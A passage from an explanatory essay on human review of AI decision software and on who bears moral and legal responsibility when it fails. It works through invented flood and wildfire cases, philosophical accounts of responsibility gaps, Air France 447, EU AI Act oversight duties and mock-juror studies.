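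By contrast, in the newer analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, AI improved people's performance more in experiments where its output came with an explanation. Both findings can be true, because an explanation that makes people more likely to follow advice helps when the advice is good and hurts when it is bad. An office should therefore test explanations on cases its system gets wrong, as well as on typical ones.

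A newer idea is to make reviewers argue against an output before they accept it. Jovchevski and colleagues describe "reflection machines", programs that prompt the reviewer to consider why the system might have produced an output, what else could explain the data, and what the system may have missed. They also propose "defeaters", signals that an output may be unreliable. For the campsite banner, a reflection machine might display the question, "If there were no flood, why would this gauge be high?" The officer might then think of the branch against the sensor. A defeater might be an alert that the gauge has sent the same value for six hours. Jovchevski and colleagues base their case mainly on how these tools should work, although they cite recent research suggesting that such prompts can strengthen people's critical abilities. They concede that a reflection machine is of little use when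 someone must decide within seconds.

Prompting reviewers to argue against outputs could also make them reject more of the right ones. Suppose the prompts raise the share of wrong outputs caught from 50 to 70 per cent, but also the share of right outputs overturned from 5 to 8 per cent. Of the original 20 errors, 6 would remain, and reviewers would add about 14 by overturning right outputs, leaving slightly more errors than with no review at all. A test that measured only the share of wrong outputs caught would miss the new errors.

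Requiring written reasons has a similar drawback. Matschak and colleagues propose requiring people to justify changing their own answer to match the AI's, which would discourage careless agreement. Requiring reasons only from people who disagree with the AI encourages it. Asking for one short reason whether people agree or disagree would avoid favouring the software, but nobody should have to write it before sending an ambulance.

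Training has a long record in aviation. *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, an opinion article in The Straits Times, says that airlines learned from past disasters to teach pilots how automation works and fails, and to have them fly by hand occasionally to keep their skills. It gives no figures for the effect on accidents. People do seem to check a system more after encountering its errors, as they did in two earlier studies cited by Kupfer and colleagues. The West Point cadets also followed wrong advice less often than members of the public, but training may not be the reason.

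An emergency office could copy both habits. Once a week, the duty officer could judge ten old sets of gauge readings before seeing the software's assessments, then review the software's worst recent mistake. This would maintain her skill and show how accurate she is on her own. The office should also include cases in which the software was right and a person wrongly overruled it, because studying only software failures may teach staff to distrust everything the software produces.

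### The case against requiring review

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that these policies can do more harm than good. He uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgement when software produces a particular output, so his criticism applies to review, not to every way people can control a system. He examined 41 documents, including laws, official guidance and material on two controversial American risk-assessment tools. The documents allow governments to use algorithms for serious decisions as long as a person takes part. Green finds that this relies on the untested assumption that people can oversee the algorithms effectively.

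According to Green, most research suggests that human reviewers cannot reliably catch an algorithm's mistakes. He thinks that a rule requiring them to do so also lets an agency introduce an inaccurate or unfair system and present it as safe. If the system then harms someone, the agency and the vendor can blame the employee who approved its output. A bad flood model may therefore stay in use for years because it has a reviewer, although officials might have refused to buy it had they known that nobody could correct it.

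Green would let a government agency use an algorithm only after justifying it in two stages. The agency would first explain in writing why an algorithm suits the decision, and give evidence that the proposed human review works and that the algorithm improves people's decisions. It would then publish the explanation, and could not use the system until the public had reviewed and approved it. Green would rule out from the start any algorithm that violates basic rights, even if a person checks every output.

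A defender of mandatory review can answer that Green sets the standard too high, because even unreliable reviewers can be worth having. If the realistic alternative is an unaided officer, the two meta-analyses suggest that an officer with software will usually do better, even if she corrects it imperfectly. Some reviewers also have information that no model has, such as a call from the campsite. And if the law stopped requiring review, agencies might remove the reviewers to save money long before they built the public process that Green wants. Much of his evidence about algorithms comes from courts, policing and welfare, where a wrong decision may take years to come to light. An emergency office can find out much sooner whether its reviewers were right, because it sees whether the flood arrives.

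This answer is a strong argument against abolishing review, which Green does not propose, but a much weaker reply to his claim that a reviewer's presence can excuse a bad system. A system can outperform an unaided officer on average and still be unfair, and an office cannot know that its own reviewers help unless it has tested them. Floods give quick feedback, but it is useful only if someone compares the outcomes with the decisions.

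Green's public approval process would be too slow in the middle of an emergency, but an office can complete it before the flood season, along with the tests. A law that requires review could also require the office to publish how many wrong outputs its reviewers catch and how many right ones they overturn. If 19 of the original 20 errors would remain after review, the office should not present the reviewers' approval as a safeguard. It could give the reviewers more time or an independent source to check the outputs against, restrict the software to informing them, or stop using the software.

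## Whether moral responsibility stays with people

A reviewer who catches few errors still has her name on the decision. Tests of her accuracy provide some of the facts needed to judge whether she is to blame for a bad result, but they can't settle the question.

An invented case helps to compare the possible answers. A wildfire is moving towards a village. The county's software recommends that everyone leave by the north road, which it rates 97 per cent certain to be passable. The duty officer has 45 seconds to approve the route before the first buses reach the junction, and she approves it. A bridge on the north road is closed, while the south road is open throughout. The convoy has to turn back, and two people die in the smoke.

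### Control and knowledge

Blame usually requires control and knowledge. The person must have been able to act otherwise in a way that would have made a difference. She must also have known what she was doing, or been at fault for not knowing. In *The responsibility gap*, a 2004 article about machines that learn, Matthias similarly requires that a person know the facts surrounding her act and be able to choose freely among suitable alternatives.

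A short deadline weakens both conditions. If the officer has 45 seconds to decide and the camera at the bridge takes a minute to open, she cannot find out in time that the road is closed. She can reject the route, but if that leaves the buses standing at the junction as the fire approaches, she hardly has a suitable alternative.

If the software gives no reasons for its ratings, the officer cannot tell whether the 97 per cent takes the bridge into account. She doesn't know what to check, and she can't correct one wrong assumption while keeping the rest of the plan. Overload can also leave her not knowing what to check, even when the information has reached her office. A notice of the bridge closure may have arrived an hour ago among sixty others. If she doesn't have time to read them all, she has to neglect some, and she can't choose sensibly which to neglect without reading them.

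These pressures rarely remove responsibility altogether, because control and knowledge come in degrees. If the officer drove past the closed bridge on her way to work, forty-five seconds is enough time to remember it. The deadline then excuses her for not opening the camera, but not for approving the road.

Institutions can also reduce people's control by making it risky to disagree with a system. Jovchevski and colleagues cite research on doctors who prescribe against the recommendations of a system called NarxCare. These doctors risk being seen as overprescribers and, in the worst case, losing their licences. A doctor who gives in still has a choice, but she deserves less blame than one who could have disagreed without that risk.

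### Blameless mistakes and culpable ignorance

The officer did not know that the bridge was closed. If the roads department never recorded the closure, she is not to blame for her mistake. But if a colleague announced it at the start of the shift and she had skipped the briefing to finish her lunch, her ignorance is her own fault, even though she could do nothing about it once the 45 seconds had begun.

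The philosopher Holly Smith analysed such cases in *Culpable Ignorance* (1983). In her example, a doctor harms a premature baby's eyes with a treatment he would have known was dangerous if he had read his medical journals. He means well when he treats the baby, so any blame has to come from his earlier failure to read, which Smith calls a "benighting act". If commanders did ignore warnings about old intelligence before the strike on Minab, their ignorance of the school also resulted from an earlier failure of this kind.

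It is harder to say how much blame the earlier fault carries. Two officers might skip the same briefing for the same reason, one on a quiet day and the other on the day of the fire. Their faults are identical, but only the second officer's is followed by two deaths. Philosophers call this moral luck and disagree about whether the second officer is more to blame or only unluckier.

An officer's responsibility also depends on what she should have known. Jovchevski and colleagues count evidence against an operator only if someone with her expertise could, with reasonable effort, have recognised that it contradicted the output. Information that was technically available does not count if the workload or the design of the screen put it out of practical reach. They apply this to reports that Israeli analysts in the Gaza war spent only seconds approving targets generated by a system called Lavender.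 They argue that if the analysts had no time to verify the targets, the resulting deaths were due to wrongful use of the system and not to automation bias. That moves much of the blame to whoever arranged the work, though an analyst who knows that she cannot check a target can still refuse to approve a killing.

### The person who decides

The simplest view is that the officer is responsible because she decided. Mahanta and Johnson write that when people remain the ultimate decision-makers, responsibility for harm rests with human judgement and not with the algorithm. A good argument for this view is that ministers who act on bad advice remain responsible for the policy, because they made the decision. Also, if consulting software could relieve people of blame, they would have a reason to consult it whenever a decision was unpleasant. Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*,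 considers the most pressing ethical risk of military AI to be that commanders may use it as a pretext for surrendering their own responsibility for judgement.

But the minister can question her advisers, ask for a second opinion and wait a day before deciding, while the officer can do none of this in 45 seconds. Mahanta and Johnson themselves distinguish formal authority from real competence, and warn that people who do not understand a system's limits become "passive validators". Filler's concern applies best to commanders, who usually have some say over the pace of work. It is a reason not to let powerful people use software to avoid blame, but it doesn't show that an officer with neither time nor information deserves blame. If she had done nothing wrong, blaming her to make other officers more careful would be unfair.

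### The argument for a responsibility gap

A responsibility gap arises when blame for a harm seems fitting but no one meets the conditions for it. Matthias begins with ordinary machines, where the operating manual specifies what the machine will do and so passes control from the manufacturer to the operator. Someone who burns down his house while using a candle normally is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible.

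A machine that keeps learning while in use has no such fixed specification. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since delivery, and the operator did not control the lift. Matthias argues that predicting such machines statistically does not solve the problem, because knowing that 97 per cent of lifts run close to their best performance does not help anyone decide who is responsible for a lift that doesn't. The officer's 97 per cent likewise does not help anyone decide who is to blame for the closed bridge.

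His argument is strongest for machines that keep learning. If the county's route software stopped learning before delivery, the county could have tested the same version the officer used. But Matthias also argues that people cannot supervise a machine that works too fast for them or has information they lack, and this second reason does fit her case.

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) argues by elimination. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. Its programmers are to blame if they were negligent, but they may have warned the army that the aircraft might attack the wrong targets. The more the aircraft learns for itself, the less they can predict or control what it does. Sparrow says that blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their adult children do.

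The commander seems a better candidate, since officers who order artillery fire accept the risk that some shells will land in the wrong place. Sparrow replies that a shell does not choose its target. If the aircraft really does choose its own, blaming the commander means blaming her for a choice she did not control. He compares such weapons to child soldiers, whose commanders don't fully control them but who are not mature enough to bear the blame themselves. That leaves the machine, which he thinks nobody can punish.

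Sparrow concludes that using such weapons would be wrong, because respect for an enemy requires at least that someone can be held responsible for killing him, and his relatives are entitled to know who decided to kill him and why. This principle concerns killing in war and applies less clearly to an evacuation, where everybody was trying to save the people who died.

Sparrow argues that keeping a person in charge does not remove the problem. He describes a fighter pilot whose screen shows aircraft as icons that a computer has sorted into friends and enemies, and asks whether we can still hold the pilot responsible if the computer is wrong. The officer is in much the same position. But a human radar operator can also mislead a pilot by an honest mistake, and most people would call the result a tragic accident. The computer's error creates a new kind of responsibility gap only if the software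 made a decision of its own, and Sparrow leaves open how far any machine does that.

### Responsibility for taking a risk

Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, agrees that blame requires control but thinks Sparrow looked for control over the wrong thing. On his definition, a person controls an outcome if it would reliably happen when she gives a certain order and reliably not happen when she doesn't. A commander who sends an autonomous weapon on patrol controls whether anyone in the area runs the risk of being bombed, even though she does not control whether the weapon bombs one particular column of soldiers.

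Himmelreich supports this with the case of a killer whose machine kills one of two captives at random. The killer doesn't control which captive dies, but nobody would excuse him for that reason. The killer also has evil intentions, so Himmelreich adds a second case, in which the leader of a mountain rescue service sends rangers to save an injured climber. The climber and one of the rangers die. The leader has to answer for taking the risk, although she may have been right to take it.

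The managers who bought the route software had more of this control than the officer did. If the 97 per cent ratings are accurate and the errors are independent, each approval has a 3 per cent chance of being wrong, and the chance of at least one wrong route in 100 approvals is 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent. The managers could therefore have been almost sure that at least one route would fail, even though they could not have known which.

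A critic can reply that having to answer for a risk is not the same as being to blame for the deaths, and Himmelreich accepts this. Whether the commander is also to blame depends on the evidence she had and how carefully she weighed it. If everyone was careful, nobody is to blame, and the critic may say that a responsibility gap remains. Himmelreich's defenders can answer that nobody would be to blame in the mountain rescue either if everyone was careful, yet nobody suspects a gap there.

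Other philosophers reject the gap for different reasons. Tigard (2021), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, treats responsibility as a flexible process that can take in new technologies. People can demand explanations and corrections as well as assign blame. The county could offer explanations and corrections after the fire, but these may not satisfy relatives who want to know whether anyone deserves blame. Peter Königs's *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* (2022) makes a more limited challenge, asking defenders of the gap to explain exactly when one occurs and why it would be so bad. If a printed map had led the buses to the same bridge through nobody's fault, few people would see a moral gap.

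Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that members of the military chain of command share responsibility for what autonomous weapons do. This describes large organisations better than a search for one culprit does. But if every member of the chain acted well, there is no blame for them to share.

Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person of high standing could accept responsibility in advance for whatever happens. The county's director might do this for every route the software recommends. The families would then know whom to ask, and the director would have a strong reason to test the software. But accepting responsibility can't make her guilty of carelessness if she was careful, just as offering to serve someone else's prison sentence doesn't make a person guilty of the crime.

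### Blaming the organisation

Sometimes an organisation makes a decision that most of its members oppose. Suppose three managers must decide whether to use the route software with 45-second approvals. They agree to use it if it is accurate enough and officers will have time to check it, and they vote on each question separately.

| | Accurate enough? | Time to check? | Personal conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
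| Manager A | Yes | Yes | Use it |
| Manager B | Yes | No | Don't use it |
| Manager C | No | Yes | Don't use it |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Don't use it |

Each condition has majority support, so under its own rule the county uses the software, although two of the three managers think it shouldn't. Christian List and Philip Pettit discuss decisions with this structure in *Group Agency* (2011). They argue that a group can have its own judgements, which can't be found by simply counting its members' opinions. On their account, a group can be responsible if it faces a choice between right and wrong, can judge the evidence, and controls which option it takes. The county meets all three requirements. It could have demanded a longer review or paid for a live link to the roads department.

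The usual objection is that an organisation acts only through people. Managers B and C accepted the voting rule, saw where it led and could have protested, so blaming "the county" might let them off too easily. List and Pettit can answer that blaming the county doesn't rule out blaming the managers as well, and that an organisation would have little reason to improve its procedures if it escaped blame whenever its members did. Their view best explains why the county should apologise and change its methods even if an inquiry finds that no individual was careless.

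### Whether some gaps are welcome

Danaher (2022) argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* that some responsibility gaps are good. People sometimes face tragic choices, in which every option wrongs somebody. Making such choices is painful, and so is taking the blame for them. For example, an officer with buses for only one of two villages may never forgive herself for her choice, though either choice would have left people behind. Danaher argues that letting machines decide can spare people some of this burden.

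The families in the second village might object that a person owes them a reason. SAPEA's argument that software should not make trade-offs between groups also counts against Danaher here. His argument barely applies to the closed bridge, because the choice between an open road and a closed one has a right answer and so is not tragic. The county wants somebody to feel responsible for finding that answer.

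### Whether the software could be responsible

List applies an argument about groups to machines in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021). A company has no feelings apart from those of its members, so if a company can be responsible, responsibility cannot require having feelings of one's own. Responsibility depends on whether an agent can understand moral reasons and act on them. An artificial system that could do this might also be responsible. Route software that only estimates whether roads are open would not be, however accurate its estimates.

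Sparrow sets a much higher standard for holding a machine responsible. He argues that it would have to be a fitting target of punishment, which requires that it can suffer in a way that moves us. If we learned that we had punished the wrong machine, we would have to feel that we had seriously wronged it. He adds that an army would gain little from such machines, since it would have to mourn them as it mourns soldiers. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* refers to the worry that there is nobody to punish as the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection.

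Someone who doubts that responsibility has much to do with punishment will find Sparrow's test too strict. But List's comparison also has a weak point, because a company contains people who can feel ashamed of what it did and change the company, while a machine may contain nobody.

### The moral crumple zone and Air France 447

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame for a system they had little control over, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she argues that this protects the technology's reputation at the expense of the nearest person. Her cases include Three Mile Island, where many people at first blamed the operators, and Air France Flight 447.

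On 1 June 2009 the flight was crossing the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed. Without reliable readings, the autopilot switched off, and two co-pilots had to fly by hand at high altitude, at night, while the captain was resting. One of them pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. It hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot switched off. All 228 people on board died.

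The pilots made serious mistakes, since lowering the nose early on would probably have saved the aircraft. But the stall warning misled them at a crucial point. It stopped when the measured speed became so low that the computers rejected the readings, and it started again when the pilot lowered the nose, which made the right action seem wrong. French investigators also found that the co-pilots had no training in manual flying at high altitude with unreliable speed readings. Elish argues that automation had taken over most of the flying, depriving the pilots of practice, but had left them with all the responsibility when it failed. Public accounts then focused on pilot error.

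The officer with 45 seconds could easily become a crumple zone. A log would show her name beside the approval, while the managers' decision to give her 45 seconds might not be recorded. Elish describes how blame can be misplaced but doesn't offer a test for where it belongs. An operator with little control may still deserve some blame, as the officer would if she had seen the closed bridge herself. Calling someone a crumple zone therefore requires showing that she gets more blame than her control and knowledge justify.

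### Meaningful human control

A signature is weak evidence that people are in control, so other criteria are needed. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven propose two conditions for such control. Under the tracking condition, the system's behaviour must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts of the situation. Under the tracing condition, someone in the chain of design and use must understand what the system can do and accept responsibility for its effects.

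The officer's software fails the tracking condition if it selects the fastest road without data on closures. The county wants to get people out alive, but the software would recommend the same road whether or not the bridge was open. The tracing condition fails if the officer doesn't know what "97 per cent" refers to, the managers never asked, and the engineers who do know have never thought about evacuations. Her approval alone meets neither condition, but an earthquake alert sent without anyone's approval can meet both if its designers set the threshold with people's safety in mind and understood how it could fail.

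This account gives engineers and managers something definite to build and test before an emergency. It is less helpful afterwards. If nobody understood the system well enough, the tracing condition has failed, but that alone does not identify who should have understood it. Whoever put the software into use without checking is a natural candidate, though that conclusion requires a further argument about their duties. Himmelreich points out that the account also sets a demanding requirement for the machine, which must respond to moral reasons, while his own definition of control requires more of the commander.

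### Comparing the verdicts on the closed bridge

| View | Who is responsible? | Premise on which the verdict depends |
|---|---|---|
| The person who decides is responsible | The officer | Formal authority is enough |
| Learning systems open a gap | Perhaps nobody | Blame requires control over this output, or the ability to predict it |
| People are responsible for risks | Mainly the managers, who may be blameless | Control over a risk is enough |
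| Organisations can be responsible | The county, perhaps with its managers | A group can judge and act as an agent |
| Some gaps are welcome | Somebody should be | Only tragic choices justify a gap |
| Machines can be responsible | Not this software | A responsible agent must understand moral reasons, or be able to suffer |

The moral crumple zone and meaningful human control do not fit in the table because neither is enough for a complete verdict. Elish gives a reason to look beyond the officer for responsibility, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set out conditions that the county may have failed to meet.

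Much of the disagreement disappears once the facts are clearer. If a caller had told the officer about the bridge a minute earlier, almost everyone would blame her at least in part. If the managers had refused to pay for closure data after engineers told them that the software needed it, most of the blame would be theirs, unless formal authority alone determines who is to blame. And if the bridge had collapsed only moments before, with nobody there to report it, even a careful human planner would have chosen the north road, and the deaths would be an accident.

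In the hard version of the case, the closure was in the software's data, but the software still recommended the north road because of a fault that thorough testing had not revealed. A human planner who read about the closure and still sent the buses that way would be grossly careless. But the software cannot be to blame, and every person involved took proper care. This fits Himmelreich's definition of a responsibility gap, in which an agent that cannot bear responsibility does something for which a person would have been responsible had they done it, and nobody is responsible.

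Matthias and Sparrow could call this version a real gap in responsibility. Himmelreich would reply that the managers knew such faults were possible, chose to run the risk and have to answer for it. Königs could ask why the deaths should trouble us more than deaths from a hidden crack in an axle. The dispute now depends on whether the software "does" anything in the sense that matters for blame, and whether answering for a risk is enough when people have died. The families may well feel that it isn't, but people can tell them truthfully what happened without finding a culprit.

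### Feeling responsible

*Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on how responsible people feel when a machine they oversee crashes. 274 people recruited online watched ten videos from a simulated delivery drone. In each video, the drone ran into trouble and six possible actions appeared on the screen. Participants had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. A simulated AI system left all six actions available to some participants, and for others greyed out all but four, two or one as unsafe. The right action was always available in the first nine rounds, but in the tenth every action led to a crash. Participants then rated statements such as "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" on a scale from 1 to 7.

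Participants with only one available action felt less responsible than the other three groups, which did not differ measurably from one another. They also felt they had contributed less to the crash and understood it less. Participants' judgements of the developer did not change with the number of options. Faas and colleagues conclude the same about judgements of the AI, but their detailed results show a difference between people with one option and people with six, so the evidence for that conclusion is weaker than their summary suggests.

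People with one option did better in the first nine rounds because their only available action was the right one. People with more options had probably crashed more drones by the time they answered, and some of their sense of responsibility may have come from those mistakes rather than from how free they felt. The participants were also not trained overseers, and no real drone was at stake.

The last round shows why feeling responsible does not prove that someone is responsible. No available action could have saved the drone, so participants with six buttons only appeared to have more power to prevent the crash than participants with one. A county could produce the same feeling in its officer by adding a second route that was also closed. Faas and colleagues warn against such pseudo-choices and argue that it would be unreasonable to hold an overseer responsible because of them.

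In ordinary life, too, people can feel more or less guilty than they are. The philosopher Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who, through no fault of his own, runs over a child. The driver will feel terrible, and we would think less of him if he didn't, but he is not to blame. A drunk driver who feels nothing after a crash is still to blame. The soldiers in the Brussels experiment felt somewhat less responsible when they had AI advice, but that doesn't show they were less responsible.

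One philosophical tradition gives feelings a larger role. P. F. Strawson argued in *Freedom and Resentment* (1962) that holding people responsible is fundamentally a matter of attitudes such as resentment, gratitude and guilt. *Responsibility gaps and technology* suggests that the dispute about AI is partly an old dispute about how much these attitudes matter. But even for Strawson, resentment can be misplaced, and it usually fades when we learn that a person couldn't have known or couldn't have helped what happened. The officer may feel guilty for years about the two people who died, but to judge whether she should, someone has to establish what she knew about the bridge and what she could have done in 45 seconds.

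## Establishing who answers when a decision goes wrong

Investigators who want to establish what an officer knew and could have done must start quickly, because some of the evidence may disappear within hours.

Suppose that at 02:14 a county's flood model estimates a 40 per cent chance of flooding at a riverside campsite, enough for a red banner. Triage software, which the county recently bought to reduce the number of alerts, downgrades the banner to amber because a second gauge shows no rise. That gauge has been stuck at the same value since 23:05. Amber alerts make no sound. The duty officer opens this one at 02:31, reads "Minor flooding possible, monitor" and moves on to the seventeen others on her list. At 02:40 a camper rings to say that water is over the footpath. She logs the call but doesn't wake the fire chief. The river reaches the tents at 03:40, and a man drowns.

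### Preserving the data and the display

Investigators should copy the data before anyone repairs the gauge, restarts the system or installs an update. They need the readings as they arrived, the software's version and settings, the alerts it downgraded and the call recordings. If staff later fill in corrected readings, the database may make it look as though the officer had them that night.

Investigators also need to know exactly what the officer saw on her screen. An investigator who opens the same alert the next morning may see a repaired gauge and a red banner, whereas the officer saw one amber line among eighteen, with the reason for the downgrade two clicks away. If nobody recorded her screen, the developer may be able to recreate it by replaying the saved data through the same version of the software.

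The timeline should record when each event happened and when the officer could have known about it. Investigators also have to check whether the clocks in different systems agree. A fire crew needed 58 minutes to reach the campsite and move everyone out, so it had to leave by 02:42. If the telephone system's clock ran three minutes fast, the camper's 02:40 call would be logged at 02:43, and the inquiry would wrongly conclude that it came too late to change the outcome.

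### What the officer could have known, checked and refused

At 02:31 the officer could have discovered the stuck gauge only by opening the alert's details. That would have taken seconds, but nobody had taught her that a downgrade could depend on a single gauge, and she had seventeen other alerts to read.

Her response to the camper's call is harder to excuse. The call contradicted the amber alert, she still had two minutes to send a crew, and the telephone log shows no other call until 02:46. But the county's written instructions told officers to wake the fire chief only for red alerts, and her supervisor had reprimanded a colleague for waking him over an amber one. She could have refused to follow the software's rating, at some risk to herself. An inquiry could reasonably find that she made a serious mistake and bears some blame for it, though less than if she had ignored an instruction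 to report any water near the tents.

### Asking everyone else the same questions

Investigators should then ask what the supervisor, the county, the river agency that owns the gauges and the software developer could have known, checked and refused. ITPro's *Does Your AI Need a Psychologist?* quotes Donna Wilczek, an executive at the software company Basware, as saying that "accountability follows ownership of the process, not proximity to the mistake". Her principle is a good reason to question others besides the officer. But software companies benefit from a rule that puts most of the responsibility on their customers, so the developer needs the same scrutiny.

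| Role | Duty | Record that shows whether they met it | Usual excuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty officer | Weigh the alert against other reports and pass on a credible danger | Recorded display, call log, details opened | "The software rated it minor" |
| Supervisor | Staff the shift, set a workable rule for escalation, and support justified overrides | Rota, instructions, past reprimands | "She could have rung me" |
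| Deploying organisation | Test the software with its staff, train them, and check what it downgrades | Test results, training records, samples of downgraded alerts | "A person made the final decision" |
| Data owner | Maintain the gauges and warn users of faults | Maintenance log, fault notices | "We only supply the data" |
| Developer | Test for foreseeable faults and disclose the limits of the product | Test reports, manual, version history | "The customer configured it" |

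Any of these excuses can be valid, so investigators have to compare each one with the records. The supervisor's is weak, because staff had learned from the reprimand not to ring anyone about amber alerts. The county never replayed old storms through the triage software or examined a sample of the downgraded alerts. It can produce a chart that names a manager responsible for oversight, but IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that such a chart proves little. Better evidence would include a reviewer's name, what she had authority to decide, when she should intervene and how to escalate.

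The river agency's maintenance log recorded the stuck gauge at 23:20. The agency's agreement with the county required a notice within thirty minutes, but nobody sent one. The developer's test report from the previous year noted that the software could mistake a stuck gauge for a calm river, but the manual left this out. The developer can't blame the county for how the county configured the software if the county could not have known about the danger.

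Investigators should assess the blame of each of these people separately, rather than divide a fixed amount among them. The agency's failure to send the notice doesn't make the officer's response to the call any better. A court that awards compensation may have to divide the payment, but that is a separate question from blame.

### Limiting hindsight bias

Hindsight bias is the tendency to think an event was more predictable than it was, once we know it happened. In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995), Kamin and Rachlinski asked some people whether a city should take precautions against a flood. They told others that the flood had happened and asked whether the city had been negligent in not taking the same precautions. Three quarters of the first group thought a flood was too unlikely to justify the precautions, while most of the second group found the city negligent. Instructions meant to counter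 the bias made no measurable difference.

Warning investigators about hindsight is therefore unlikely to be enough. A better method is to hide the outcome from the people who assess the decision. Ten officers from other counties could receive the file as it stood at 02:40, with the amber alert, the written instructions and the camper's call, and say what they would have done. They should also judge similar files from nights when nothing happened, so that they don't assume every file ended in a death. If most of them would have waited, the officer was not unusually careless, but waiting may still have been wrong, because a bad practice can be common.

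Investigators should also count the occasions on which the same decision did no harm. Suppose an amber alert and a caller's report had coincided on 12 earlier nights, and the river had flooded on three of them. That suggests a flood risk of about 25 per cent, although 12 nights allow only a rough estimate. Under the cost-loss rule, this risk easily justifies sending a crew, so investigators could judge the officer's decision wrong without relying on the fact that a man drowned. But she didn't have the figure, which the county could have worked out from its own records, and the county had told her to wait for a red alert.

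### European law on AI and defective products

If the county were in the European Union, its duties under the AI Act would depend on what the software is for. The Act's high-risk list includes emergency calls, dispatch and patient triage. The European Commission's *Essential Services* classifies software that ranks calls by urgency as high-risk, along with software that predicts a wildfire's course and recommends where to send crews, even if staff make the decision. It places software that identifies flood-prone regions out of scope.

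The county's flood model therefore seems to fall outside the high-risk rules. Its triage software is harder to classify, because the colour of the alert determines whether anyone wakes the fire chief. The examples are only guidance, and the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) were still a draft in May.

If the triage software is high-risk, its developer must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Under the official text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The developer must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that this focus on developers doesn't adequately address design and working conditions as causes of the bias,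 and that the awareness requirement is hard to enforce. An officer who understands automation bias may still not have time to open eighteen alerts.

The European Commission's *Article 26* says that the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". If it controls the input data, it must make sure they are relevant and sufficiently representative. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must suspend use and inform the developer or distributor and the authorities. It must report a serious incident immediately. It must also keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. An inquiry that opens after that could find that the county had lawfully deleted the logs.

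These duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, which include emergency dispatch. For high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028. Systems already in use by the relevant date are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. But those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change, so the county might have almost four more years. The military exemption, in Article 2, covers only systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

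The AI Act does not provide compensation for the drowned man's family, but they might have a claim against the developer under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product. They would have to prove that the software was defective and caused the death, but not that the developer was careless. A court could order the developer to disclose evidence, and presume that the software was defective if the developer refused. The new directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and the older directive still covers earlier products.

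### The law of armed conflict and Japanese disaster law

In war, Article 57 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target, and to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but states widely accept the duty to take feasible precautions as customary law, which binds them without a treaty.

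Breaking this duty is not automatically a war crime, but the Asser Institute explains in its analysis of the strike on the school in Minab that gross failures to verify a target can be evidence of the intent, knowledge or recklessness that such a crime requires. It adds that if planners used targeting software without configuring it to rely on recent data, that failure would itself breach the duty of precaution. An inquiry should therefore preserve the software's settings as well as the order to strike.

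Japan's State Redress Act of 1947 makes a public body pay when an official exercising public authority unlawfully harms someone, intentionally or through negligence. The body can recover the money from the official only if the official acted intentionally or with gross negligence. One case concerned Okawa Elementary School, where 74 pupils and ten staff died or went missing in the March 2011 tsunami after waiting in the playground for most of an hour. The official hazard map placed the school outside the danger area. In 2018 the Sendai High Court held the city and prefecture liable, partly because school and education officials should have examined the map critically and prepared a better evacuation plan beforehand. The Supreme Court let the judgment stand in 2019. Similar reasoning would put more weight on how the county prepared for floods than on what its officer did at 02:40.

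### How jurors and managers assign blame

Jurors and managers often judge people who followed or overruled software. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors in invented malpractice cases. In one case, a radiologist missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. His mistake was the same in every version, but participants read different information about an AI system that had also examined the scan.

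| What participants read | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No mention of AI | Over 56% |
| AI missed the bleeding too | 50% |
| AI missed it too, and participants learned how often its negative results are wrong | About 33% |
| AI found the bleeding | Nearly 75% |

The radiologist fared almost 20 percentage points worse after missing something the AI had found than with no AI. Chance could explain the smaller difference between 56 and 50 per cent. Michael Bernstein, who led the research, suggests that people tend to think of AI as magic that gets everything right, and judge radiologists more kindly when they learn that AI makes mistakes.

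Whether a radiologist reads a scan before seeing the AI's result also affects the verdict. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports a March 2026 follow-up with 282 mock jurors, in which the AI always flagged the bleeding. Nearly 75 per cent found that the radiologist had failed in his duty of care when he read the scan only after seeing the flag, compared with 53 per cent when he had also read it beforehand. He reached the same wrong conclusion in both cases.

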